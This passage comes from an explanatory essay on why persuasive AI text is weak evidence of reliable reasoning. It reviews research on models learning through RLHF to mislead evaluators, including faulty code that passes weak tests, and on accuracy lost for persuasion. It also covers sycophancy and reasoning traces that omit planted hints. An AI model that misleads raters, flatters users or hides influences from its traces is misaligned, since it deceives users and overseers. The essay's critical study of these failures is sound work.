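Now suppose that a language model will write the letter for anybody for $1. Both programmers gain $99 by sending one, so both do, and the employer learns nothing. For the letter to be informative, it has to cost a weak programmer more than an able one. Raising the price to $90 for everyone wouldn't help, because both programmers would still send it. But a letter that cost the able programmer $1 and the weak one $101 would work, because only the able one would send it.

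Biologists have reached a similar conclusion about animals. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022), a philosophy paper that uses research on animal signals to defend photographs and videos as evidence, gives the example of carotenoids, pigments that make some animals yellow, orange or red. The immune system also needs them. A healthy animal can spare some for display, but a sick one would risk its life by doing so. Bright colours therefore indicate health, even though a healthy animal gives up little to produce them.

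Other signals are reliable because the sender's body makes them hard to fake. Funnel-web spiders compete for webs by vibrating them, and the vibration depends on the spider's weight. A spider that feels a rival at least 10% heavier than itself retreats without a fight. The biologist Susan Riechert found that light spiders won when she attached weights to their backs. In much the same way, a language model can help a weak job applicant write like a stronger one.

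Spence's model applies to the page about the medicines if we consider the developer's effort, since a chatbot doesn't decide whether a well-written answer is worth the trouble. Ten years ago, it would have been hard to build a program that wrote clear, varied pages about drug interactions without also giving it good information about drugs, because the easiest way to get such pages was to have experts write them. Today the same training gives a developer convincing prose on almost every subject, but making the model reliable on a particular subject takes further work, and a convincing page no longer shows that anyone has done it.

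### Cheap answers that people rightly trust

An answer that takes almost no effort to produce can still be trustworthy. People are right to trust a calculator, and they do so because its answers have been right when anyone checked and because engineers know how the machine adds. They don't trust it because its answers look convincing. A faulty calculator would display a wrong total in the same digits, so the look of the answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.

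When text is easy to produce, how good it looks is weaker evidence that its source is reliable, but this doesn't make the source any less reliable. A chatbot could earn trust through its track record, as calculators have, but it would take more checking because a calculator uses one procedure for all the numbers it can handle, while a model that is right about common pairs of drugs may still be wrong about rare ones.

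### Showing only the best of twenty

When text takes little effort to produce, people can make many attempts and keep the best, which can weaken the evidence even if the quality of a typical text stays the same. In the earlier example, the reliable source wrote convincingly in 90% of its attempts and the unreliable one in 10%, so a single convincing text raised a reader's confidence that the source was reliable from 70% to about 95%.

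But suppose that someone has the source write twenty texts and shows her only the most convincing. The unreliable source fails on any one attempt with probability 0.9, so the chance that at least one of its twenty attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

The reliable source is almost certain to produce at least one convincing text. The likelihood ratio is now 1 divided by 0.88, or about 1.1, and her confidence should rise only to 73%. Most of the damage occurs within the first few attempts:

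| Attempts, with only the best shown | Chance that an unreliable source has a convincing text to show | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after reading, from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.0 | 95% |
| 2 | 19% | 5.2 | 92% |
| 5 | 41% | 2.4 | 85% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.5 | 78% |
| 20 | 88% | 1.1 | 73% |

A person who needs a day to forge one convincing report is unlikely to write twenty and discard nineteen. A chatbot can write twenty pages in a few minutes, so a user can easily generate several answers and keep the most convincing. People do this when they post the most impressive of several answers online, or keep asking a chatbot to try again until they like the reply. In the second case the reader is the one selecting, and may not realise that this makes the final answer weaker evidence of reliable reasoning.

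The calculation assumes that the twenty attempts are independent. Twenty answers from one model to one question will usually resemble each other, so they count as fewer than twenty independent attempts and the ratio falls less. The calculation also assumes that whoever picks the text cares only about how convincing it is. A pharmacist who generated twenty pages and gave the reader the most accurate one would be helping that reader.

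Hiding the failures ruins the evidence. If she saw all twenty texts, she could easily tell the two sources apart, because she would expect about eighteen convincing ones from the reliable source and about two from the unreliable one.

### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert looked for this kind of change on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, for which about 212,000 workers sent 2.7 million applications. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site gave some paying members a tool that writes proposals for them.

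The researchers measured the signal in a proposal by having one of Meta's language models score it on nine criteria. Five concerned whether the worker had tailored the proposal to the job, and these counted double. The other four covered qualities such as good grammar and relevant skills. A proposal copied almost word for word from another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. Scores ran from 0 to 18. The researchers measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job and the application.

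Before ChatGPT, proposals roughly fit Spence's model. Proposals that took longer to write were more tailored, even among those by the same worker. Employers valued tailoring enough that an increase of one standard deviation in the tailoring score improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by about $26, when prices mostly ran from $30 to $250. The score also predicted good work. Among workers who got the job, the chance of finishing it with a five-star rating was about 1.7 percentage points higher for each extra point.

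The average worker spent under a minute and a half reading the job post and applying, so a difference of a minute or two in effort was enough to make a proposal informative. Employers valued only the tailoring; their willingness to pay for the other four qualities, including good English, was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A worker could polish a general proposal once and paste it into a hundred applications, so an employer could learn little from it about that worker and that job.

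After ChatGPT, the pattern mostly disappeared. Proposals written with the site's tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Three extra points had once raised the chance of getting the job by 30% to 40%, but by the end of the period they raised it by about 10%. The value of a standard deviation in the score fell from about $26 to about $15. Scores varied more than before, but a higher score no longer predicted a five-star result. Time spent on a proposal still predicted one, but employers can't see that time, and among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower.

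Between the two periods compared, language models also changed other things, such as which jobs employers posted and how well freelancers could do them. The later results on finished jobs also come from only 1,659 hires, against 8,185 for the earlier period. Even so, the upper end of the later estimate's margin of error is about half a percentage point per extra score point, well below the earlier estimate of 1.7. The breakdown seems real, though ChatGPT may not account for all of it.

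The paper's most quoted figures come from a simulation, in which the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to data from before ChatGPT and then removed written signals from it completely. In the actual market, employers still put some value on a high score. Employers in the simulation came out very slightly ahead because a 5% fall in wages made up for hiring weaker workers.

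Employers on the site could at least learn from how each job turned out, and soon after ChatGPT appeared, they began to value tailored proposals less. The reader with the medicines rarely gets such clear feedback.

### Complex prose in scientific papers

Scientific writing provides a second test, with readers who know their subject. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review). To identify papers written with the help of a language model, they compared the wording of each abstract with that of abstracts from before 2023 and GPT-3.5 rewrites of those earlier abstracts. They measured the complexity of the writing by the length of its sentences and words. As a stand-in for quality, they used whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published the paper by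 June 2024.

Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of language-model use, but less likely if they did. Both results held in all three preprint collections studied. Papers with signs of model use also had more complex writing on average. The same pattern appeared in 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference, where the measure was expert reviewers' scores rather than publication.

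If model use had only made complex prose available to everyone, you would expect complex prose to stop predicting quality and its likelihood ratio to be near 1. The ratio for LLM-assisted papers fell below 1, meaning that complex prose predicted lower quality. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex machine-written language often disguises weak science. Perhaps authors with less to report left more of the writing to the model, which uses long words. Reviewers may also have recognised the style and marked papers down for it, in which case the reversal partly reflects their prejudices. The study can't separate these explanations, and the researchers say it doesn't establish cause and effect.

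The study has other limits. Its detector works from abstracts and almost certainly misses authors who edit the model's text heavily, so the LLM-assisted group probably contains a disproportionate number of careless users. The papers also predate models that write long reasoning traces. Complex prose isn't the same as convincing prose, although earlier research found that readers think more highly of papers with clear but complex language. Still, the study shows fairly well that a rule of thumb that worked for one group of papers would have misled anyone who applied it to the other.

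An editor usually can't tell which group a paper belongs to. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will fall back on the author's reputation or university. That would be bad for scientists who write in a second language, since they seem to have gained the most from the new tools. After adopting the tools, researchers with Asian names posted between 43% and 89% more papers, depending on the collection, than similar researchers who hadn't.

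### Fake videos and carnivorous flowers

People trust videos partly because faking one used to be slow and expensive, according to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019). A deepfake is a realistic video, made with machine learning, of something that didn't happen. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, Fallis (2020) argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry. He uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's measure of information, which amounts to the likelihood ratio. Deepfakes lower this ratio because they make a video of an event more probable when the event never happened. *Real Fakes* (Harris, 2022) explains this with Fallis's example of snakes. Coral snakes are venomous and have bright stripes, but some harmless king snakes have similar stripes. Where those king snakes live, stripes are weaker evidence of venom, even though the coral snakes are the same.

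Now that chatbots can easily produce convincing text, text written by people is also weaker evidence of its author's competence. A pharmacist who posts an accurate, anonymous page about two drugs is as competent as she would have been in 2015, but a stranger who finds her page now has less reason to believe it, because a chatbot could have written one just like it. How much less depends on the reader's expertise, since another pharmacist could still tell a good page from a bad one.

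*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* accepts that deepfakes reduce the information in videos but denies that the threat is serious. It argues that most people who share photographs and videos want them to be accurate, that newspapers and scientific journals punish those who fake them, and that an honest picture is much easier to produce than a fake. In 2022, a convincing deepfake required a graphics processor, editing and dubbing skills, plenty of time and a lot of good footage, while even a child could take a real photograph with a phone. The reply was fair then, but it relies on fakes being harder to produce than the real thing, and video generators have since made that difference much smaller. For text from a language model, the difference was never large.

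Another of the paper's arguments carries over better. Insects visit flowers for pollen, and some flowers only look as if they have any. If a wasted visit does little harm, insects can benefit from continuing to visit even when most of the flowers are fakes. If the fakes are carnivorous, even a few may make visiting a bad idea. How reliable a signal has to be depends on what happens when it is wrong. A convincing page from a chatbot is probably good enough for choosing a film, but a reader deciding whether to take two drugs together should want much better evidence.

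Harris argues that the likely presence of fakes in an environment can by itself prevent a person from gaining knowledge there, even when what she has found is genuine. On this view, the page about the medicines could be correct and the reader still wouldn't know that her drugs are safe together, because the chatbot could easily have given her an equally convincing page that was wrong. Philosophers disagree about what knowledge requires, but the reader can decide what to do based only on how likely the page is to be right.

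### Tests built for people

Even if expertise were still hard to fake, it could be a mistake to infer reliable reasoning from a language model's persuasive answer. When a pharmacist clearly explains how enzymes break down a drug, people assume that he can also say which prescriptions will clash. That assumption is usually safe because human abilities tend to go together. A language model's abilities may not go together in the same way.

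*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a formal argument about exams. An exam includes only a few of the possible questions, but it can still test understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong and make the same mistake in every haiku he writes, so one question is enough to reveal the misunderstanding.

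Let f stand for somebody's interpretation of a concept, meaning a rule that sorts every possible example into valid and invalid, and let f* be the correct one. The researchers call a set of questions S a keystone if it is a smallest set for which, for every interpretation f that a human might have,

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = f^*$$

By definition, any person who answers the keystone questions correctly must have understood the whole concept, but the definition doesn't cover models. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no human would, it might answer the keystone questions correctly and still get other questions about the concept wrong. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word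 that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly said that it didn't.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time when asked to write an example to specification, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. They were also wrong about 28% of the time when deciding whether something was an example, which the researchers report as 0.55 on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing.

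In a second test, models wrote examples of a concept and later judged whether those examples were right. On the same kind of scale, inconsistency averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. In a third test, models wrote new questions related to exam questions they had answered correctly, then answered the new questions and marked their answers. The average disagreement score was 0.62, which corresponds to disagreement in roughly 31% of the markings. One model correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then marked its own answer as wrong.

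Mancoridis and colleagues call this last figure a lower bound, because a model might also approve a wrong answer that it had misunderstood. That holds only if every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept, and a careless slip or an ambiguous question could also cause a disagreement. The tests also rank the models differently. On the second test, o3-mini did best and GPT-4o worst, but on the third GPT-4o did better than o3-mini, so the tests may not measure a single weakness.

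A more basic problem is that the researchers didn't give people the same tasks. They say the tasks are not too hard and give examples of mistakes that no one who understood the concept would make. That is plausible for the rhyme but less obvious for judging whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias. Most teachers have met students who can recite a definition but not apply it. The researchers partly concede this, saying we might not credit a student with understanding the quadratic formula until we had seen her use it a few times. When they required models to use a concept correctly several times as well as define it, later performance improved only modestly. This makes the result harder to dismiss, but without human scores nobody can say how much of the gap between defining and applying a concept is peculiar to models.

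The models in the main test included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well out of date, and newer ones may do much better on the same tasks. Even if they do, whether a good explanation shows an ability to apply it still depends on the kind of mind or machine that gave it. Someone has to test this for models rather than assume it from experience with people.

Test results are still useful. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that correctly answers 95% of a random sample of exam questions should do about as well on other questions from the same exam. Similarly, a reader with 200 checked answers about pairs of drugs would know something about how reliable the model's answer on the next pair is, but she might learn very little about that from 200 excellent explanations of how enzymes work.

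## Training that rewards convincing text

When developers train a model on people's approval, they change the model itself, unlike someone who generates twenty pages and keeps the most convincing one. The trained model writes more of what people liked. The page about the two medicines may be convincing because training made the model good at convincing people, whether or not the model is right about drugs. Philosophers of science have long argued over a similar explanation for the success of scientific theories.

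### Why do scientific theories succeed?

Scientific realists hold that science seeks the truth and sometimes finds it. Hilary Putnam, defending this view in 1975, wrote that no other philosophy avoids making the success of science a miracle. Musgrave's *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism* treats this argument as an inference to the best explanation, in which a theory's truth best explains why its predictions keep coming true. The reader with the medicines reasons similarly when she feels that only a competent process could have written her page.

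Bas van Fraassen offered a different explanation in 1980. A Darwinian would explain why a mouse runs from a cat by pointing out that species that failed to cope with their enemies no longer exist, rather than by saying that the mouse recognises its enemy. Van Fraassen argued that theories also face fierce competition, and that scientists discard the ones that fail. So it's no surprise that the surviving theories are successful, whether or not they are true.

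Realists reply that discarding failures explains why scientists now hold successful theories, but not what makes any one of them succeed or why it should go on succeeding. Peter Lipton imagined a club that admits only people with red hair. The rule explains why all the members have red hair, but explaining why a particular member has it would require looking at something like her genes. *The Coincidentalist Reply to the No-Miracles Argument* answers that someone who has explained why we have successful theories doesn't also have to explain the success of each one. Other defenders of van Fraassen add that we expect a species that has survived so far to keep surviving, unless its environment changes or new competitors arrive.

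### The same argument about a model

Van Fraassen's argument also applies to a chatbot. Developers rewarded the model for answers that people liked, and training made such answers more common. That is enough to explain why its pages are convincing, so the reader doesn't need to assume the model is also reliable about drugs.

The realist reply also applies here. Past rewards don't explain how the model writes a convincing page about two drugs that no rater ever asked about. It must have learned something that works on new questions. But it could have learned either pharmacology or what people look for in a page about pharmacology, and either would help it convince the next reader. The reply gives reason to believe that the model has a lasting ability, but doesn't show which one.

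The selection argument damages the reader's inference more than it damaged scientific realism. Theories survive by getting observations right. Van Fraassen accepted that the surviving theories do this, and doubted only that we should believe their claims about things nobody can observe. A model selected this way, with wrong answers about drugs discarded and right ones kept, would serve the reader well. But human-feedback training selects for approval, and a rater can approve of a wrong answer about two drugs that are dangerous together.

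Musgrave also gives the example of a scientist who finds that P is 3 when Q is 0, and 10 when Q is 1. She draws a straight line through the two points and gets P = 7Q + 3. Nobody should be impressed that her formula fits those two measurements, because she used them to construct it. If she then measured P at Q = 2 and got 17, that would be a real success. Developers similarly used people's approval to construct the model, so we should be no more impressed when it wins approval than when the line fits its first two points. It would be more impressive if the model were right about something that no rater could have judged.

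### Where approval and correctness separate

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things a developer might reward: whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and how highly an automatic substitute for that person scores it. Developers want correctness, but they usually train on the automatic score.

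Developers begin by asking people to rate outputs. Checking which outputs are correct may take several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for the number of ratings needed, so developers often rely on one person who spends a few minutes. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people missed subtle errors and approved flawed answers that were assertive, wordy or flattering. A rater who compares two pages about the medicines without time to look up either drug will probably choose the page that reads better.

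Developers then train a reward model, a second program that learns to predict the ratings. It can score far more outputs than people could, but it learns only from the raters' judgments. If the raters approved wrong answers that sounded authoritative, the reward model will tend to give such answers high scores, and it also makes mistakes of its own.

Finally, developers train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This favours anything that raises the score, including whatever fooled the raters, even if their approval was a fair guide to correctness in the original outputs. Wen and colleagues describe this as a consequence of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less accurate once it is a target.

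A little arithmetic shows how weak the reward for being right can be. Let c be the share of the model's answers that are correct, and suppose that raters approve a share a of the correct answers and a share b of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is

$$A = ca + (1-c)b$$

In the exam experiment, people who saw the reasoning trace accepted 75% of correct answers and 54% of wrong ones. If half of a model's answers were right, such raters would approve 64.5% of its answers overall. Increasing the share of right answers to 60% would raise approval to 66.6%. Keeping the share at half, but making the wrong answers convincing enough that raters approve 64% of them, would raise overall approval to 69.5%, an increase more than twice as large.

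The gain from an extra correct answer is a − b, which measures how well the raters tell right from wrong. With raters who approved 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, ten more correct answers would gain nine approvals instead of two. We need experiments to learn which improvement is easier to make through training, because the formula doesn't show this.

### Two small models

Wen and colleagues trained two seven-billion-parameter models. One answered two-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. The other wrote programs to solve difficult problems. The researchers then paid people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which, and paid more for correct judgments. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes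 each.

The researchers tried two reward models for the passage questions. They trained one on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the other on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. There weren't enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

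The table's acceptance rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The last column is calculated from those rates and doesn't appear in the paper. It gives the likelihood ratio of acceptance if the evaluators had accepted every correct answer, so the real ratios can't have been higher.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Highest possible likelihood ratio, before and after |
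|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0%, then 65.1% | 2.4, then 1.5 |
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7%, then 70.2% | 2.1, then 1.4 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6%, then 47.9% | 3.4, then 2.1 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. When the reward was based on judgments of similar answers, evaluators misjudged 42.9% of the model's answers before training and 58.5% afterwards, which is worse than random guessing. They seem to have tried just as hard, since they used the full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. The trained models were better at making wrong answers look well supported and at writing faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

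The programming result is relevant to human feedback even though no person supplied the reward, because the automatic reward approximated human evaluators' verdicts. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. The automatic reward had a correlation of 0.59 with their verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. Actual correctness had a lower correlation with their verdicts, at 0.49.

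As a control, the researchers also trained models with correctness as the reward. These models did get better at the tasks, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. On the passage questions, though, the models' arguments were generally unconvincing and led evaluators to say they were unsure, because training had rewarded only the choice of answer. So a model can become more reliable without becoming more persuasive, and someone who judged it by its arguments might not notice the improvement.

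This can happen even if the model does not intend to deceive. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity to spot faulty programs. It had been almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write such programs, but it was not much better than guessing on their own model.

The experiment shows that ordinary training on approval can make errors more convincing, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in today's chatbots. The models were small, the evaluators had little time, and Zhu and colleagues saw a similar effect in only one of their two models. On the other hand, Wen's readers could check answers against the passage, while the reader with the medicines has nothing to check her page against.

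### Persuasion and accuracy in larger models

Studies of political persuasion provide evidence about much larger models. They differ from the medicines case because the researchers told the models to persuade, and because political opinions usually aren't simply right or wrong. However, the factual claims a model makes to support an opinion can be true or false.

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation. The researchers used another model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims, after confirming that its ratings largely matched those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate.

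Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims. Telling them to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to be as persuasive as possible. That instruction also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With it, 62% of the claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

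One part of the study closely resembles human-feedback training. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to pick the best of 12 or more candidate replies at every turn. This is the same kind of selection as in the earlier example, where only the best of twenty pages was shown. In the open models, it raised persuasion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Those changes are small, but the procedure only chose between replies and didn't retrain the model that wrote them.

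The difference between two versions of GPT-4o was larger. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Outsiders can't see exactly what OpenAI changed between them, so rewarding approval may or may not have caused the difference.

More persuasive models aren't always less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of different sizes the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Telling one model to use made-up information increased its inaccurate claims by 2.5 points but didn't make it significantly more persuasive. They think the inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of persuasion than a cause of it. A model that produces many claims will convince more people, and unless something else keeps the claims accurate, more of them may be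 wrong.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more. AI also beat professional fundraisers at persuading people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity.

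The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and spent a minute and a half on each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The limited AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. It presumably knew just as much about the issues, so its loss of persuasiveness is little evidence about the quality of its reasoning. Someone who took the longer messages as a sign of a better process would have been responding mainly to the amount of information.

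Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot. If people like these supplied the ratings for training, a reward model could easily learn to favour long lists of claims without learning to favour true ones.

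When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect on opinions of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. This fading matters for elections, but the reader with the medicines will probably act on her page the same day.

### Agreeing with the user

Raters may also approve of an answer because it agrees with them. Researchers call a model's tendency to give such answers sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company said it had relied too heavily on users' short-term feedback.

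Giving raters more time won't necessarily solve this problem. A pharmacist who is wrong about a pair of drugs may mark down the answer that corrects her, however long she has to read it. Most users who click a thumbs-up button aren't trying to judge whether an answer is correct.

In the 2025 persuasion study, giving models information about participants, such as their existing views, added only about 0.4 points to persuasion. But a sycophantic answer doesn't have to change the user's mind, because she already leans towards its conclusion. If the reader mentioned that she hoped to take both medicines tonight, the answer on the page might be yes because of that hope, which would also make her more willing to believe it.

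People quickly noticed the problem with GPT-4o because the flattery was obvious. A model that was slightly too ready to answer yes to questions about drugs would be much harder to notice, because each answer would look like ordinary reassurance.

### When training rewards correct answers

Developers also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, by comparing a maths answer with the known solution, running a program against tests, or verifying a formal proof. An answer that fails the check gets no reward, however convincing the argument for it.

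The selection argument gives some reason for confidence in a model trained on good checks, although it undermines confidence in a model trained on approval. With good checks, training strengthened whatever produced correct solutions, which explains why the model solves such problems.

The checks have to be thorough. Wen's team used automatic tests in both versions of the programming experiment. When a program had to pass only the two simplest tests, training made faulty programs more convincing. When it had to pass all the tests, about 34 per problem, correctness improved and evaluators became better at judging how confident to be. A developer could truthfully describe either version as "training on automatically checked answers".

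Developers may have trained a chatbot by rewarding both correct answers and answers that people approved of. The first reward could make an answer correct and the second could make it pleasant to read, but the reader can't tell from the text alone how much each contributed.

### Questions nobody can check

Many of the questions people ask can't be checked automatically. A developer could reward a model for matching a database of known drug interactions, which would favour correct answers about the drug pairs it covers. It would be much harder to check whether two drugs are safe for a patient whose kidneys work poorly and who hasn't mentioned a third medicine.

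Musgrave's account of partly successful theories suggests how cautiously we should generalise from a model's success. "All swans are white" is false because Australia has black ones, but it serves birdwatchers in Europe well. We can explain its success there by the narrower truth that all European swans are white, which gives us no reason to expect white swans in Australia. Similarly, a model's success on checked maths problems gives us good reason to think it reliable on maths problems of that kind, but doesn't settle whether it is reliable in medicine.

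There are some reasons to expect skill at mathematics to carry over partly to medicine. Working in steps and noticing contradictions are useful in both subjects, and practice at arithmetic should help with calculating a dose. The small model that learned modular addition developed a method that worked on sums it had never seen, but they were the same kind of sums it had practised. A model can't learn from algebra that one drug slows the breakdown of another, because that is a fact about the drugs and has to come from another source.

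Training on checked answers can also teach a model to guess, a habit that is harmful elsewhere. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both receive no reward, a guess with a 10% chance of being right receives more on average than "I don't know". Developers can avoid this by penalising wrong answers or by including problems that lack necessary information, where the right response is to say so. Otherwise, a model could become excellent at maths but still be too willing to answer a patient's question about medicines without first asking for the details it needs.

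Researchers could measure how far the benefits extend by rewarding correct answers in some subjects, then testing the model in others where they know the answers but gave no rewards. For drugs, they could give the model the laboratory findings needed to predict interactions that scientists discovered only after its training ended. Correct predictions would be like the scientist's third measurement, because nobody used those results to build the model. This test couldn't cover questions whose answers nobody will ever know, but success in several unrewarded subjects would make it more reasonable to expect success in another.

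## Written reasoning steps as evidence of the process

So far the reader with the medicines has seen only a finished page. Many chatbots also let her open a reasoning trace, the text that the model wrote before its answer. Suppose the trace names the enzyme that breaks down each drug, discusses whether either drug affects bleeding, concludes that neither does, and ends with the answer yes. She might feel that she can now see how the model reached its answer instead of having to infer it.

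But the same network also produced the trace. A model trained on many written explanations of people's thinking would probably produce something that reads like a pharmacist thinking aloud, whether or not those steps led to the answer. The reader therefore has to ask what best explains the trace, just as she did with the page.

Users may not be seeing the reasoning steps the model wrote. Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary instead.

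Some researchers also assume that traces are accurate. According to *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used traces treated them as a way to understand how a model works. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so.

### Plausible traces and faithful ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its result. People often confuse the two. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may base a legal decision on reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction.

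They argue that nobody can tell from reading an explanation whether it is faithful, because anyone who already understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. If a panel of pharmacists rated the reader's trace as excellent, they would be judging its pharmacology, not whether it shows how the model reached its answer.

An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words it supposedly relied on. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People who trust answers with sensible-looking highlights will be better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decided. So even if traces slightly improved people's judgments in the exam experiment, that isn't evidence that the traces were faithful.

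Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every explanation of a complicated model to be unfaithful somewhere, because it has to leave things out. A single counterexample is therefore easy to find and doesn't prove much. They recommend asking how faithful the explanations are for a particular model and kind of task. For the reader, that would mean asking how faithful this model's traces are on questions about pairs of drugs.

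### Planting a hint

Because researchers can't observe everything that influences a model's answer, they can add an influence and look for it in the reasoning trace. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint.

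Young (2026) reviews the earlier results in *Lie to Me*. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert regularly influenced models' answers, even though the models never mentioned those cues in their written reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on two models trained to write out long reasoning. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

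Young ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download. Written hints changed 10,276 answers, and 69.7% of the traces for those answers included an acknowledgment of the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not consistently higher for larger models.

The share of hints acknowledged in the traces also depended on the kind of hint. It was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 53.9% for those presented as a Stanford professor's opinion, and 35.5% for those presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation. If the reader mentions that she hopes to take both medicines tonight, her remark is more like the professor's opinion than the stolen answer key.

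The lowest of these figures may be too low. The hint about an earlier conversation changed only 650 of almost 6,000 answers, and some of those may have changed by chance, because Young asked each question without a hint only once. Moving the wrong answer to the top of the list, a much weaker nudge, produced 186 such changes. If about that many of the 650 changed by chance, there was no influence to mention in their traces, and the true rate would be closer to 50%.

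The result also depends on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that he counted more kinds of responses as acknowledging a hint, and that the model may have changed between the studies. When he applied a second scoring method to his own data, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%.

Rates like these show roughly how much a reader learns when a trace doesn't mention a possible influence. Let p be the probability, before she opens the trace, that her stated hope changed the answer. Let f be the share of real influences that such traces mention. If a trace never mentions her hope when it made no difference, then

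$$P(\text{influence} \mid \text{no mention}) = \frac{p(1-f)}{p(1-f) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose she starts by thinking there is a 20% chance that her hope changed the answer, and the trace doesn't mention it:

| Model and study | Influences mentioned | Chance that her hope changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Chen and colleagues | 25% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Chen and colleagues | 39% | 13% |
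| DeepSeek-R1, Young | 75% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, Young | 90% | 2% |

The trace gives her some reassurance in every row, though not much in the first two, and only about an influence she has already thought of. A trace may mention a planted hint and leave out something else that mattered. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes experiments that changed ordinary prompts to find out what a model's behaviour depended on. Some traces gave no false reason but left out so much that nobody could have predicted the model's behaviour from them.

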